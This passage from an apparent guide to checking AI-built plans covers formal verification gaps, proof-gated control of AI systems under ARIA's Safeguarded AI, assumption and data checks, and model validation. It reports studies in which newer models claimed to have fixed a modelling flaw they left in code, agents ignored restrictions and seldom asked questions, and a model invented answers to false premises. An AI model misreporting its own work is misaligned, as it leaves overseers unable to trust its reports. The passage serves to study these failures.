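Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that never made anything smaller could also satisfy this theorem. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzzing experiment in which another AI agent, unaware of the proofs, ran the program more than 105 million times.

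The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the archive reader, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory trying to read it.

The other was in Lean's own runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If a file gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value a 64-bit unsigned integer can hold, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

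A specification can also be wrong from the start. Symbolic Software (2026) found an error in a Cryspen library's specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. The error dated from the first version in August 2024. Checking the proof that the code matched the specification should have exposed it, but the build settings made the checker accept the proof unchecked. The project's status page still listed the component as verified.

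Cryspen acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a proof about source code does not automatically apply to the program people run, because they must also trust the compilers, the system libraries and any unverified code. The Ethereum Foundation examined proofs for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and listed different unproved assumptions, including the consistency of memory and the correctness of certain lookup tables. A list like this is more useful to a buyer than the label "verified".

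Developers can sometimes close such gaps with another proof. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of some account-balance checks. The company later proved that the C++ code was equivalent to the model. Writing the model had exposed a design bug before anyone implemented the checks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also think that combining AI with formal methods is an excellent way to find bugs, but that an AI-run proof effort does not by itself settle whether the code is correct.

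Formal proofs have a good record where people have specified the right properties. The operating-system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 stops programs from learning information without permission on a common type of processor. Proofcraft's announcement links to a list of assumptions.

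### Guaranteeing AI safety by proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using proofs to limit what an AI system does in the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. A *gatekeeper* built on this approach would let an AI system act only when such a proof exists.

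Nobody can prove that the world model is true. Mathematicians can prove what follows from an assumption about patients or power grids, but only observation can support the assumption itself. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, develops this criticism. In the comments, a proponent replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer for software, but it helps less when a plan's safety depends on people, weather or disease, which nobody designed.

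Proponents also suggest using conservative models, which allow for more possibilities than are likely to occur. A conservative model of the clinic could assume only that at most 3 + 5t patients arrive in any period of t hours, and that no consultation takes more than 12 minutes. It need not assume that patients arrive at random or in any other pattern. Under this model, if one doctor sees patients in order of arrival without a break, nobody waits more than 24 minutes.

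The proof is short. Suppose a patient arrives t hours after the doctor last started work with nobody waiting. By then at most 3 + 5t patients have come, including this one, so at most 2 + 5t are ahead. Seeing them takes at most (2 + 5t)/5 hours, which is t hours and 24 minutes. Since t hours have already passed, the patient waits at most 24 minutes.

The guarantee holds for every pattern of arrivals within the limits, whereas a simulation could test only a small fraction of them. But if a minibus brings eight patients at once, the last of them may wait 84 minutes. The manager could allow for this by changing the limit to 8 + 5t. The guaranteed maximum would then be 84 minutes, which may be too long to be useful, and allowing for every conceivable emergency would leave almost nothing guaranteed.

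Runtime checks partly solve this problem. The clinic could count arrivals and call a second doctor as soon as they exceeded the limit. The manager could then use the tighter model on ordinary days and find out when it no longer applies. This works only if the clinic measures the right things and still has time to respond. A count of arrivals would not show that the doctor had gone home ill, and a warning after an irreversible action would come too late.

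The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes work on models that "soundly over approximate" real applications, which is the conservative approach. The programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds runtime checks of whether new observations fit the model. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme funds tools to help people check them for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

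The programme has become less ambitious about controlling AI systems themselves. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks international agreement is less likely to come in time, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme also moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools because AI was advancing faster than expected. It is due to end in late 2027.

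The choice of cybersecurity fits the evidence so far. Engineers can examine a program's code, and they can describe a processor much more exactly than an epidemic. Ammann suggests that researchers may have to check scientific models of climate or disease for consistency instead of correctness. They could prove that a model's parts do not contradict one another, but they would still need data to find out whether the model describes the real climate or epidemic.

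## Checking the assumptions and the input data

Every calculation or proof starts from assumptions and numbers, and somebody should check these before comparing the plan's predictions with events. The National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), a review of a planned US store for nuclear waste, identifies conceptual problems and uncertain data as the most common sources of error in most uses of models. Checking assumptions and data takes little effort and can be done before a plan is carried out, for example before a clinic opens.

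### Listing the assumptions

The reviewer writes down each assumption as a sentence that could be false. For the original clinic plan, the list would include:

- Patients arrive at even intervals.
- Every consultation takes ten minutes.
- The doctor works the whole session without a break.
- Nobody leaves because of the queue.
- A shorter wait does not attract more patients.

Beside each sentence, the reviewer notes the evidence for it, who could confirm it, and whether the recommendation would change if it were false. For example, the clinic's receptionist could reject the first assumption in a minute.

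The AI system's explanation of its plan is a poor source for a list of the plan's assumptions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 AI-written programs and found at least two unstated assumptions in every one, and 3.8 on average. People could identify them only by inspecting the code. Many concerned software details such as data formats and error handling, but these can matter too. For example, if the clinic's program silently drops every record without a consultation time, it drops all the patients who gave up and went home.

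An analysis can list its assumptions without having checked them. In *How Far Are We?* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues had AI systems write full solutions to 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate mathematical modelling contest. The systems often stated plausible assumptions, but in the low-scoring solutions, the most common fault at the assumptions stage was that the systems had not checked them. The study used older models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and o4-mini.

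### Hartford Civic Center

Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center, a sports arena in Connecticut, collapsed under wet snow. The building was empty, but more than 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there the evening before. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, and the weight of the snow squeezed the bars in its top layer lengthwise.

A slender bar under compression usually fails by bowing sideways, which engineers call buckling. For an ideal bar with hinged ends, the load at which this happens is

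P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and L is the length over which the bar can bow freely. Diagonal braces make L shorter and the bar stronger. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* explains that the designer and the software used an unbraced length of 4.57 metres for the top bars. Along the edges of the roof, however, nothing prevented the bars from bending out of plane, according to Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, which cites the 1978 investigation. Those bars could bow over about twice the assumed length, and doubling L reduces P to a quarter.

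Besides the faulty bracing, the design used bars with a cross-shaped section, which bend and twist more easily than tubes. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) reports that some top members were overloaded by more than 800%, and that the engineers had analysed the roof loads only on a simplified model of the frame. When the overloaded bars buckled, their load passed to other bars, which buckled in turn.

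More accurate arithmetic would not have corrected the assumed length. An engineer could probably have found the error by comparing the computer's input with drawings of the edge joints. During construction, the roof also sagged twice as far as the computer analysis had predicted. Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, write that people ignored this warning, and they blame overconfidence in the computer results for much of the failure. According to UNC Charlotte, a construction photograph shows two top members bowing.

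### London's Millennium Bridge

Reviewers can check only the assumptions they think of. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and carried up to 2,000 people at a time. It swayed sideways so much that people had trouble keeping their balance, and it closed two days later, according to Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues*.

People push to the left and right as they walk across a bridge. If 2,000 people walk independently, most of these pushes cancel out. The total of random forces grows roughly with the square root of their number, so it is typically as large as the push of about 45 people walking in step. This calculation assumes that the walkers do not react to the bridge. On a bridge that moves sideways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and their pushes can then add to the movement.

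Whether the sway grows depends on the bridge's damping, which is how quickly it loses the energy of a vibration. If each walker's reaction cancels 1/200 of the damping, then with 100 people on the bridge, half the damping remains and any sway dies away. With more than 200, the sway keeps growing until people stop or change how they walk. A trial with 50 people would show almost no sign of the problem.

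*The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) describes the designers' research after the bridge opened. The research showed that the sway was unrelated to the bridge's unusual form and that many other bridges would sway under a similar crowd, as Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* explains. Newland (2003), in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*, notes that others had documented the effect before, but few engineers knew about it. A search for footbridges that had swayed sideways might therefore have helped the designers more than a more detailed calculation of their own bridge.

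The engineers stopped the sway by adding damping. The usual explanation was that walkers had fallen into step with the bridge, but *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* cites measurements that show no sign of this when the sway begins. The sway may instead start because people keep their balance mainly by changing where they put their feet. More damping helps under either explanation, but the two might give different limits for a safe crowd size.

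The same kind of search works for a plan. A reviewer can look for similar plans that went wrong and ask which quantities, such as the clinic's number of patients, might change because people react to the plan.

### Building a rival model

Another way to find a bad assumption is to build a second model that explains the same facts differently. While the Vajont reservoir in the Italian Alps was filling in November 1960, almost a million cubic yards of rock slid into it and made a wave about two metres high, according to *Vajont Dam (Italy, 1963)*. Some experts feared a much larger and deeper slide from the mountain above. Scientific American's *October 9, 1963* reports that the project instead adopted a model with shallow sliding surfaces. The geologist Pietro Caloi had proposed this model in 1960, but he changed his mind a year later.

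The dam's owner asked Augusto Ghetti, a hydraulic engineer at the University of Padua, how large a wave a landslide could make. In 1961 and 1962 he tested a model of the reservoir at a scale of 1:200, with different water levels, sliding surfaces and volumes of material. He used only gravel for the landslide, and he released either the eastern or the western part of the slope, never both at once. In the worst test, the wave ran about 30 metres up the shore. The tests led to a recommended water level of 700 metres above sea level.

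The operators let the water rise to 710 metres in 1963 and then began to lower it. The level was back near 700 metres on 9 October, when 270 to 280 million cubic metres of rock slid into the reservoir, according to *The Vajont Landslide* (Genevois and Tecca, 2013). The whole slope came down together, and the wave climbed more than 200 metres up the opposite side of the valley. The dam survived with little damage, but at least 50 million cubic metres of water flooded the villages in the valley and killed almost 2,000 people (Environment & Society Portal, *Expecting Disaster*).

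Ghetti's results may have been accurate for the slides he tested. Testing a rival model, in which the whole slope failed as one mass, would have required releasing both parts together. To order that test, the owner needed to know only that the safe water level might depend on which geologist was right.

Groundwater scientists have tried to count how often their first conceptual model is wrong. These models describe where water enters the ground, which rock layers carry it and where it leaves. In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) calls new data that invalidate the accepted model a "surprise". He estimates that surprises occur in 20% to 30% of model analyses, but describes his data as limited. The true rate could be higher, because people find surprises only when they collect new data, or lower, because they remember surprises better than uneventful projects.

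A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model's assumptions are right. Modellers usually calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit known data. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, warns that this often produces a good fit even when the conceptual model is wrong.

*Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* (Enemark, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) reviews 59 groundwater studies that used competing models. Ideally, the models contradict one another and together cover every plausible explanation, but several researchers consider full coverage impossible in practice. The reviewers also found that modellers struggle to find data that both distinguish between the models and matter for the decision.

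The clinic example shows why the choice of data matters. Suppose every consultation lasts exactly ten minutes. In one model, five patients an hour arrive at random, while in the other an hourly bus brings all five at once.

| Average wait | Random arrivals | Hourly bus |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Two doctors | about 1 minute | 8 minutes |

The clinic now has one doctor, and it would be hard to tell an average wait of 25 minutes from one of 20 with only a few days of data. A list of arrival times from one morning would answer the question.

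Some modellers avoid rival models by choosing whichever assumption predicts the most harm. Enemark and colleagues point out that the choice depends on which harm they consider. For example, assuming that a clinic will have many patients is cautious about waiting times, but it could lead the clinic to pay for a doctor it does not need.

### Where the numbers came from

For every important input, the reviewer should find out who measured it, when and where, and whether it is the quantity that the plan needs. Suppose the AI system proposes that the clinic send a van to nearby villages to give flu vaccinations. The clinic would receive $25 per vaccination and pay $10 for the vaccine, which leaves $15. The AI predicts this surplus for the season:

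60 days × 40 people × $15 − $30,000 running costs = $6,000

The manager asks where the figure of 40 people a day came from. The AI found it in a three-year-old report about a van in a large city. The number is real, but it comes from a different place and time.

AI systems seem to notice a missing number more readily than an unsupported one. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four small language models word problems with an extra, unsupported premise. One problem asked how much money Jones would make from 14 items, without giving a price. The model replied that the total could not be determined when the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, but answered $42 when the premise was that he sold each item for $3. Adding a premise with a usable number made the four models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to report that information was missing.

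Madiraju acknowledges that it can be reasonable to accept a figure from the person asking the question, and nobody had told the models to reject such figures. Accepting a figure is more dangerous when it comes from a web search or another AI agent. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) found a similar weakness using 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises. Several models did relatively well when a number was missing but struggled when the change affected a condition or a qualifying word. No model did well on all six types of change.

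Language models vary widely in how often they make up answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 such questions, including ones that assumed something nonexistent was real. It made up an answer to 69% of them, at least 42 percentage points more than any comparable model. Asking a model to check the premise first may not help much. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B rated the soundness of real questions from Reddit, giving an average of 0.93 out of 1 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with false premises.

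A number that was once right can also go out of date. This can do the most harm in war. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains in dispute.

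A simple precaution is to store the date of observation with every record and set an age at which somebody must confirm the record again. The file's date isn't enough, because a clerk may copy a three-year-old count of patients into a spreadsheet created today.

### Varying the inputs

A reviewer cannot check every number equally thoroughly. *Sensitivity analysis* shows which inputs matter most by varying them and recording how much the result changes. For the vaccination van, the manager writes down a plausible range for each input and recalculates the surplus at both ends of that range, keeping the other inputs fixed.

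| Input | AI's value | Source | Plausible range | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per day | 40 | Old report from a city | 30 to 45 | −$3,000 to $10,500 |
| Vaccine price | $10 | Last year's invoice | $9 to $11 | $8,400 to $3,600 |
| Days in use | 60 | Hire calendar | 55 to 62 | $3,000 to $7,200 |
| Running costs | $30,000 | Recent quotation | $29,000 to $32,000 | $7,000 to $4,000 |
| Fee | $25 | Signed contract | Fixed | $6,000 |

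The number of people is the only figure that can turn the surplus into a loss by itself. The van breaks even at just over 33 people a day, so the manager should spend any available time checking whether more than that will come.

The ranges need as much thought as the calculation. If the manager had changed every input by 10%, the fee would have looked most important, because a 10% cut in it would remove the whole surplus. But the contract fixes the fee, and the real uncertainty is how many people will come.

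Changing one input at a time can also make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose 35 people come each day, the van runs for 55 days, the vaccine costs $11 and the running costs are $32,000. Any one of these changes alone would leave a surplus, but together they produce a loss of $5,050.

The CovidSim epidemic model is a much larger example. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London used it in 2020 to predict the effects of measures against Covid-19, and its results influenced British policy. Critics of the code doubted whether anyone could reproduce those results. Stephen Eglen, a University of Cambridge researcher, then ran the released code and reproduced the team's main published results with only small differences. This showed that the program gave essentially the same answer when run again with the same inputs, but it was not evidence that the inputs were right.

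*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) examines how uncertainty in the program's inputs affects its predictions. The program has 940 inputs, too many to vary together. The researchers chose 60 after discussions with the Imperial team and changed them by up to 20%, according to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*. They then narrowed the 60 to the 19 that mattered most. Trying three values for each of the 19, in every combination, would still take more than a billion runs. Edeling and Crommelin explain that they instead used a method that concentrates the runs on the inputs with the most effect.

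The program magnified the uncertainty in those 19 inputs by up to 300%. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), three inputs caused half of the overall variation in the results: the disease's latency period, the delay before an infected person self-isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The last two depend on how people behave, so government policy can change them, which makes this finding more useful to a minister than a single predicted number of deaths.

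Edeling and colleagues also found that CovidSim's results differed substantially from observed data, and concluded that varying the inputs was not enough because the model's structure matters too. The van plan has the same limitation. If a quarter of the people who use the van would otherwise have been vaccinated at the clinic, only 30 of the 40 patients each day bring in new money, and the clinic loses $3,000. The manager would not discover this by varying the five inputs in the table, because none of them represents those patients.

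### Information that AI systems do not ask for

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, ask about such gaps. They removed details such as the place, the period or the technical terms from well-specified questions and recorded what the agents did. The table gives the results for the vaguest versions of one set of questions.

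| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Answers to incomplete questions scored 60% to 65% lower than answers to the complete questions when researchers judged them by what the complete question had asked. Citation accuracy did not change significantly in the tests that measured it. One complete question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question did not mention surgery, the answer was mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and a reader who checked its citations would probably not have noticed that it was answering a different question.

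In three of four comparisons, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise mainly the most serious gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. Still, a manager can correct a stated assumption.

Agents that carry out tasks are also reluctant to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of models and controlling software on 48 computer tasks, with complete instructions and with different kinds of gaps. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, but only 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, the agents finished as many tasks as with complete instructions but obeyed the restriction in only 4.7% of runs.

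The low figure is partly a product of the test, because nobody can reliably obey an unstated rule. The agents could still have asked what they were allowed to do, but with three of the four controlling programs they asked a question in only about 9% to 11% of the runs with gaps, and with the fourth in 27%. The researchers did not answer these questions, which lowered the success rates. They estimate that full answers would have raised success with a missing goal from 12.5% to about 37%.

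Training can make agents ask clarifying questions more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before acting on 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those where the instructions needed no clarification.

Users may need to supply the missing facts, and a plain description of them is sometimes enough. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk. In one task, child-welfare hotline workers had to decide which reports to investigate. They needed to know how likely a child was to be reported again if nobody stepped in, but the records also included children who had received help.

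Suppose, for example, that 60% of the children in one group would be reported again without help, and 20% with it. If workers helped 90% of them, only 24% of the group would be reported again. In a second group, 30% would be reported again without help, and nobody helped them. A program trained on all the records would rank the second group as the greater risk, although children in the first are twice as likely to need help. One solution is to train the program only on children who did not receive help.

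Without a hint, none of the older models' programs handled this correctly in the child-welfare task. The newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did so in 23% of cases. In 57% of cases, they mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code, though they often said that they hadn't. When the request explained in ordinary language how help affects the outcome and when workers would use the prediction, the newer models wrote a suitable program in 448 of 450 cases across three subjects.

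Users may not correct an AI's bad choices. Zhang and Coston cite a study in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measure to use and which population to study.

Even the right program, which trains on children who did not receive help, depends on the assumption that they were otherwise similar to children with the same recorded details who did. If workers investigated whenever a caller sounded frightened, but nobody recorded this, the children who were not investigated were safer than their records suggest, and the program underestimates the risk to those who were. When Zhang and Coston told the models which method to use, the newer ones named any such assumption in only 21% of their suitable programs, and the older ones in 2.4%. A hotline worker who saw the assumption written down could probably explain at once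 why it was false.

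## Comparing predictions with field data

A plan may predict the wrong waiting time even if everyone at the clinic accepts its assumptions. The manager can check the predictions against field data, which are measurements from the real system. As with the standard of evidence, the manager should settle the details of the test before seeing any results.

The manager first chooses the quantity and the conditions that matter for the decision. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, uses the example of a traffic model that helps a city decide which roads to build. If the model has to handle rush hour, planners should test it with rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning.

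Errors can cancel out within a single quantity. *Validation in Fusion Research* (2008) describes ranking measurable quantities by how much their values depend on a combination of other effects. The average wait would rank high because it depends on arrivals, consultation lengths and the doctor's breaks. The manager should therefore also compare some simpler quantities, such as arrivals per hour.

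Next, the manager writes down how large an error would be acceptable, for example ten minutes, and sets aside some data for the test. If the manager calibrates the simulation with January's waits, a match with January is no longer evidence that the model is right, so the test needs data that wasn't used in the calibration, such as February's.

Holding back some data to test a model often fails in practice. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, describe hydrologists who calibrate a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. The model typically does badly on the test, so they adjust it again. They have then used all the data for calibration and have none left for testing.

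The records must also include the conditions at the time. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) distinguishes experiments in which researchers measured all of a model's inputs from those in which they measured only some. If nobody wrote down which February mornings had a second doctor, the manager does not know how many doctors to simulate each morning.

### The error and its uncertainty

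ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) gives a method for the comparison itself. The error E is the prediction S minus the measurement D. Suppose a revised simulation predicts an average wait of 20 minutes, and the clinic measures 35:

E = S − D = 20 − 35 = −15 minutes

Some of this gap may have nothing to do with the model. *Verification and Validation* (2021), a paper on simulating turbulence, separates the modelling error, which the manager wants to know, from three other errors. Nobody knows the exact size of those three, but the manager can estimate a typical size for each:

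- Numerical error, from simulating a limited number of patients: 1 minute.
- Input error, from counting arrivals for only a few weeks: 4 minutes.
- Measurement error, from waiting times that the receptionist noted by hand: 3 minutes.

The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

u = √(1² + 4² + 3²) = √26 ≈ 5.1 minutes

Squaring the three errors before adding them allows for the fact that independent errors partly cancel. Adding them directly would give 8 minutes, which would be right only if all three were in the same direction. Squaring also gives the largest error the most weight. If the manager removed the numerical error completely by simulating millions of patients, the total would fall only from 5.1 to 5.0 minutes. Counting arrivals for a few more weeks would help much more.

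If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 95% chance that the modelling error is within two uncertainties of E, or between about −25 and −5 minutes. Zero is well outside this range, so imperfect data and a short simulation are unlikely to explain the gap. The model itself has a fault that makes its predicted waits too short.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose the receptionist forgets to record patients who give up and go home. The simulation then gets too few arrivals, and the measured average leaves out some of the longest waits. The same mistake affects both sides of the comparison, so the manager cannot treat the resulting errors as independent. ASME has a separate procedure for measured quantities that share a source of error.

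The manager still has to find the cause. ASME's worked example is a heat exchanger, a tube with metal fins, and includes a second version of the model that accounts for how easily heat crosses the joint between fin and tube. The clinic's missing detail could be just as small. If 4.8 patients an hour arrive at random and every consultation takes exactly ten minutes, the long-run average wait is 20 minutes. If the doctor also spends 50 seconds writing notes after each patient, the average wait rises to 35 minutes.

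The manager would need new data to test whether adding the notes to the simulation solves the problem. The measured 35 minutes cannot serve as the test because it was the reason for the change.

### How a useless model can pass

Suppose the manager had only guessed the number of arrivals, and the input uncertainty was 20 minutes instead of 4. The combined uncertainty would then be 20.2 minutes, and an error of −15 minutes would no longer be evidence of a fault. The same simulation would pass because the manager knew less about its inputs. But a prediction of 20 minutes that could be wrong by 40 minutes would not help the manager decide how many doctors to hire.

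The manager therefore has to ask separately whether the modelling error is small enough for the decision. With an acceptable error of ten minutes, four invented comparisons would come out like this:

| Error | Combined uncertainty | Likely modelling error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 5.1 | −25 to −5 | The model has a fault, probably too large to accept |
| −15 | 20.2 | −55 to 25 | The data cannot settle the question |
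| −2 | 3 | −8 to 4 | No fault found, and accurate enough |
| −4 | 1.5 | −7 to −1 | The model has a fault but is accurate enough |

The last row shows that a model can fail the test for faults and still be useful. With enough good data, the manager could find a fault in almost any model.

*Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023) applies both tests to simulations of a turbulent jet. For one measure of how fast the jet spreads, the error was 0.024 and the validation uncertainty was 0.018. The researchers did not take this error, about 1.3 times the uncertainty, as a sign of a systematic fault. But they had also set an acceptable error of 0.004, based on the uncertainty of the experiment. Subtracting the whole validation uncertainty from the error still left 0.006, so the simulation failed the second test.

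A pass applies only to the validation domain, the range of conditions in which someone has compared predictions with field data. If the clinic's records cover mornings with four to five arrivals an hour, a prediction for seven is an extrapolation.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at more than half of US hospitals, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but there was little published evidence of its accuracy.

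In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. They looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 (dates from HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations.

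The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

MedCity News (2021) misreported the model's AUC as accuracy when it wrote that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. A model that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93% of these hospitalisations but would have caught no sepsis cases. The article's other figures are more informative, showing that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients but caught only 7% of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed.

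Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts but missed more cases. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63, because it summarises performance at every threshold.

The two sides had also counted different things as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Tests of the same model elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

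Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. This time the company's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones.

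Most alerts would still be false. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. At a threshold that catches 60% of them, the model also flags about 17% of the patients without sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, that is about 25 correct alerts and 163 false ones, so only 13% of flagged patients have sepsis. At the other three sites, the share was 20% to 26%. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts.

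An alert can also affect the data that researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt those orders. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version without showing clinicians its scores. They trained it on patients from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024. They judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis.

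| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. For a hospital that wants to use the model on its wards, that figure is more relevant than the overall 0.89.

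The second version is better but has not fully replaced the original. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Returning to groundwater forecasts

A hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but groundwater models may forecast water levels or the spread of pollution years ahead. Somebody then has to compare the forecast with what happened years later. Hydrologists call this a *post-audit*.

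Oreskes and colleagues cite several post-audits by the hydrologist Leonard Konikow and his co-workers, in which models that had matched past data well often predicted the future very poorly. They also cite a 1992 review by Anderson and Woessner of five post-audited models. All five had passed the usual comparison with past data, but none had predicted the future accurately. The review is not a reliable estimate of how often today's models fail, because it covers only five models from the early decades of computer simulation.

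Typically, either the conceptual model was wrong or the modellers had not anticipated a change in conditions such as climate. In several cases they had also calibrated the model on data from a period too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

An auditor can often tell a wrong model from a wrong forecast of conditions by rerunning the old model with the conditions that actually occurred. Suppose the clinic's simulation assumes 4.8 arrivals an hour and predicts an average wait of 20 minutes for the spring, but the real average is 45 minutes. If 5.4 patients an hour came, the manager can rerun the simulation with that number. The long-run average is now 45 minutes, so the queue model was sound and the forecast of arrivals was wrong. If the result had still been far from 45, the manager would have to look for a fault in the model. This works only if the clinic has kept the old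 program and its inputs.

### Simulated people

Some plans depend on how people will behave, and researchers have begun to simulate people with language models. The researchers give a model a description of a person, such as a 40-year-old nurse who rents a flat, and ask what that person would say or do. Thousands of these simulated people can answer a survey or talk to one another. Their answers sound like those of real people, so they are easy to mistake for evidence.

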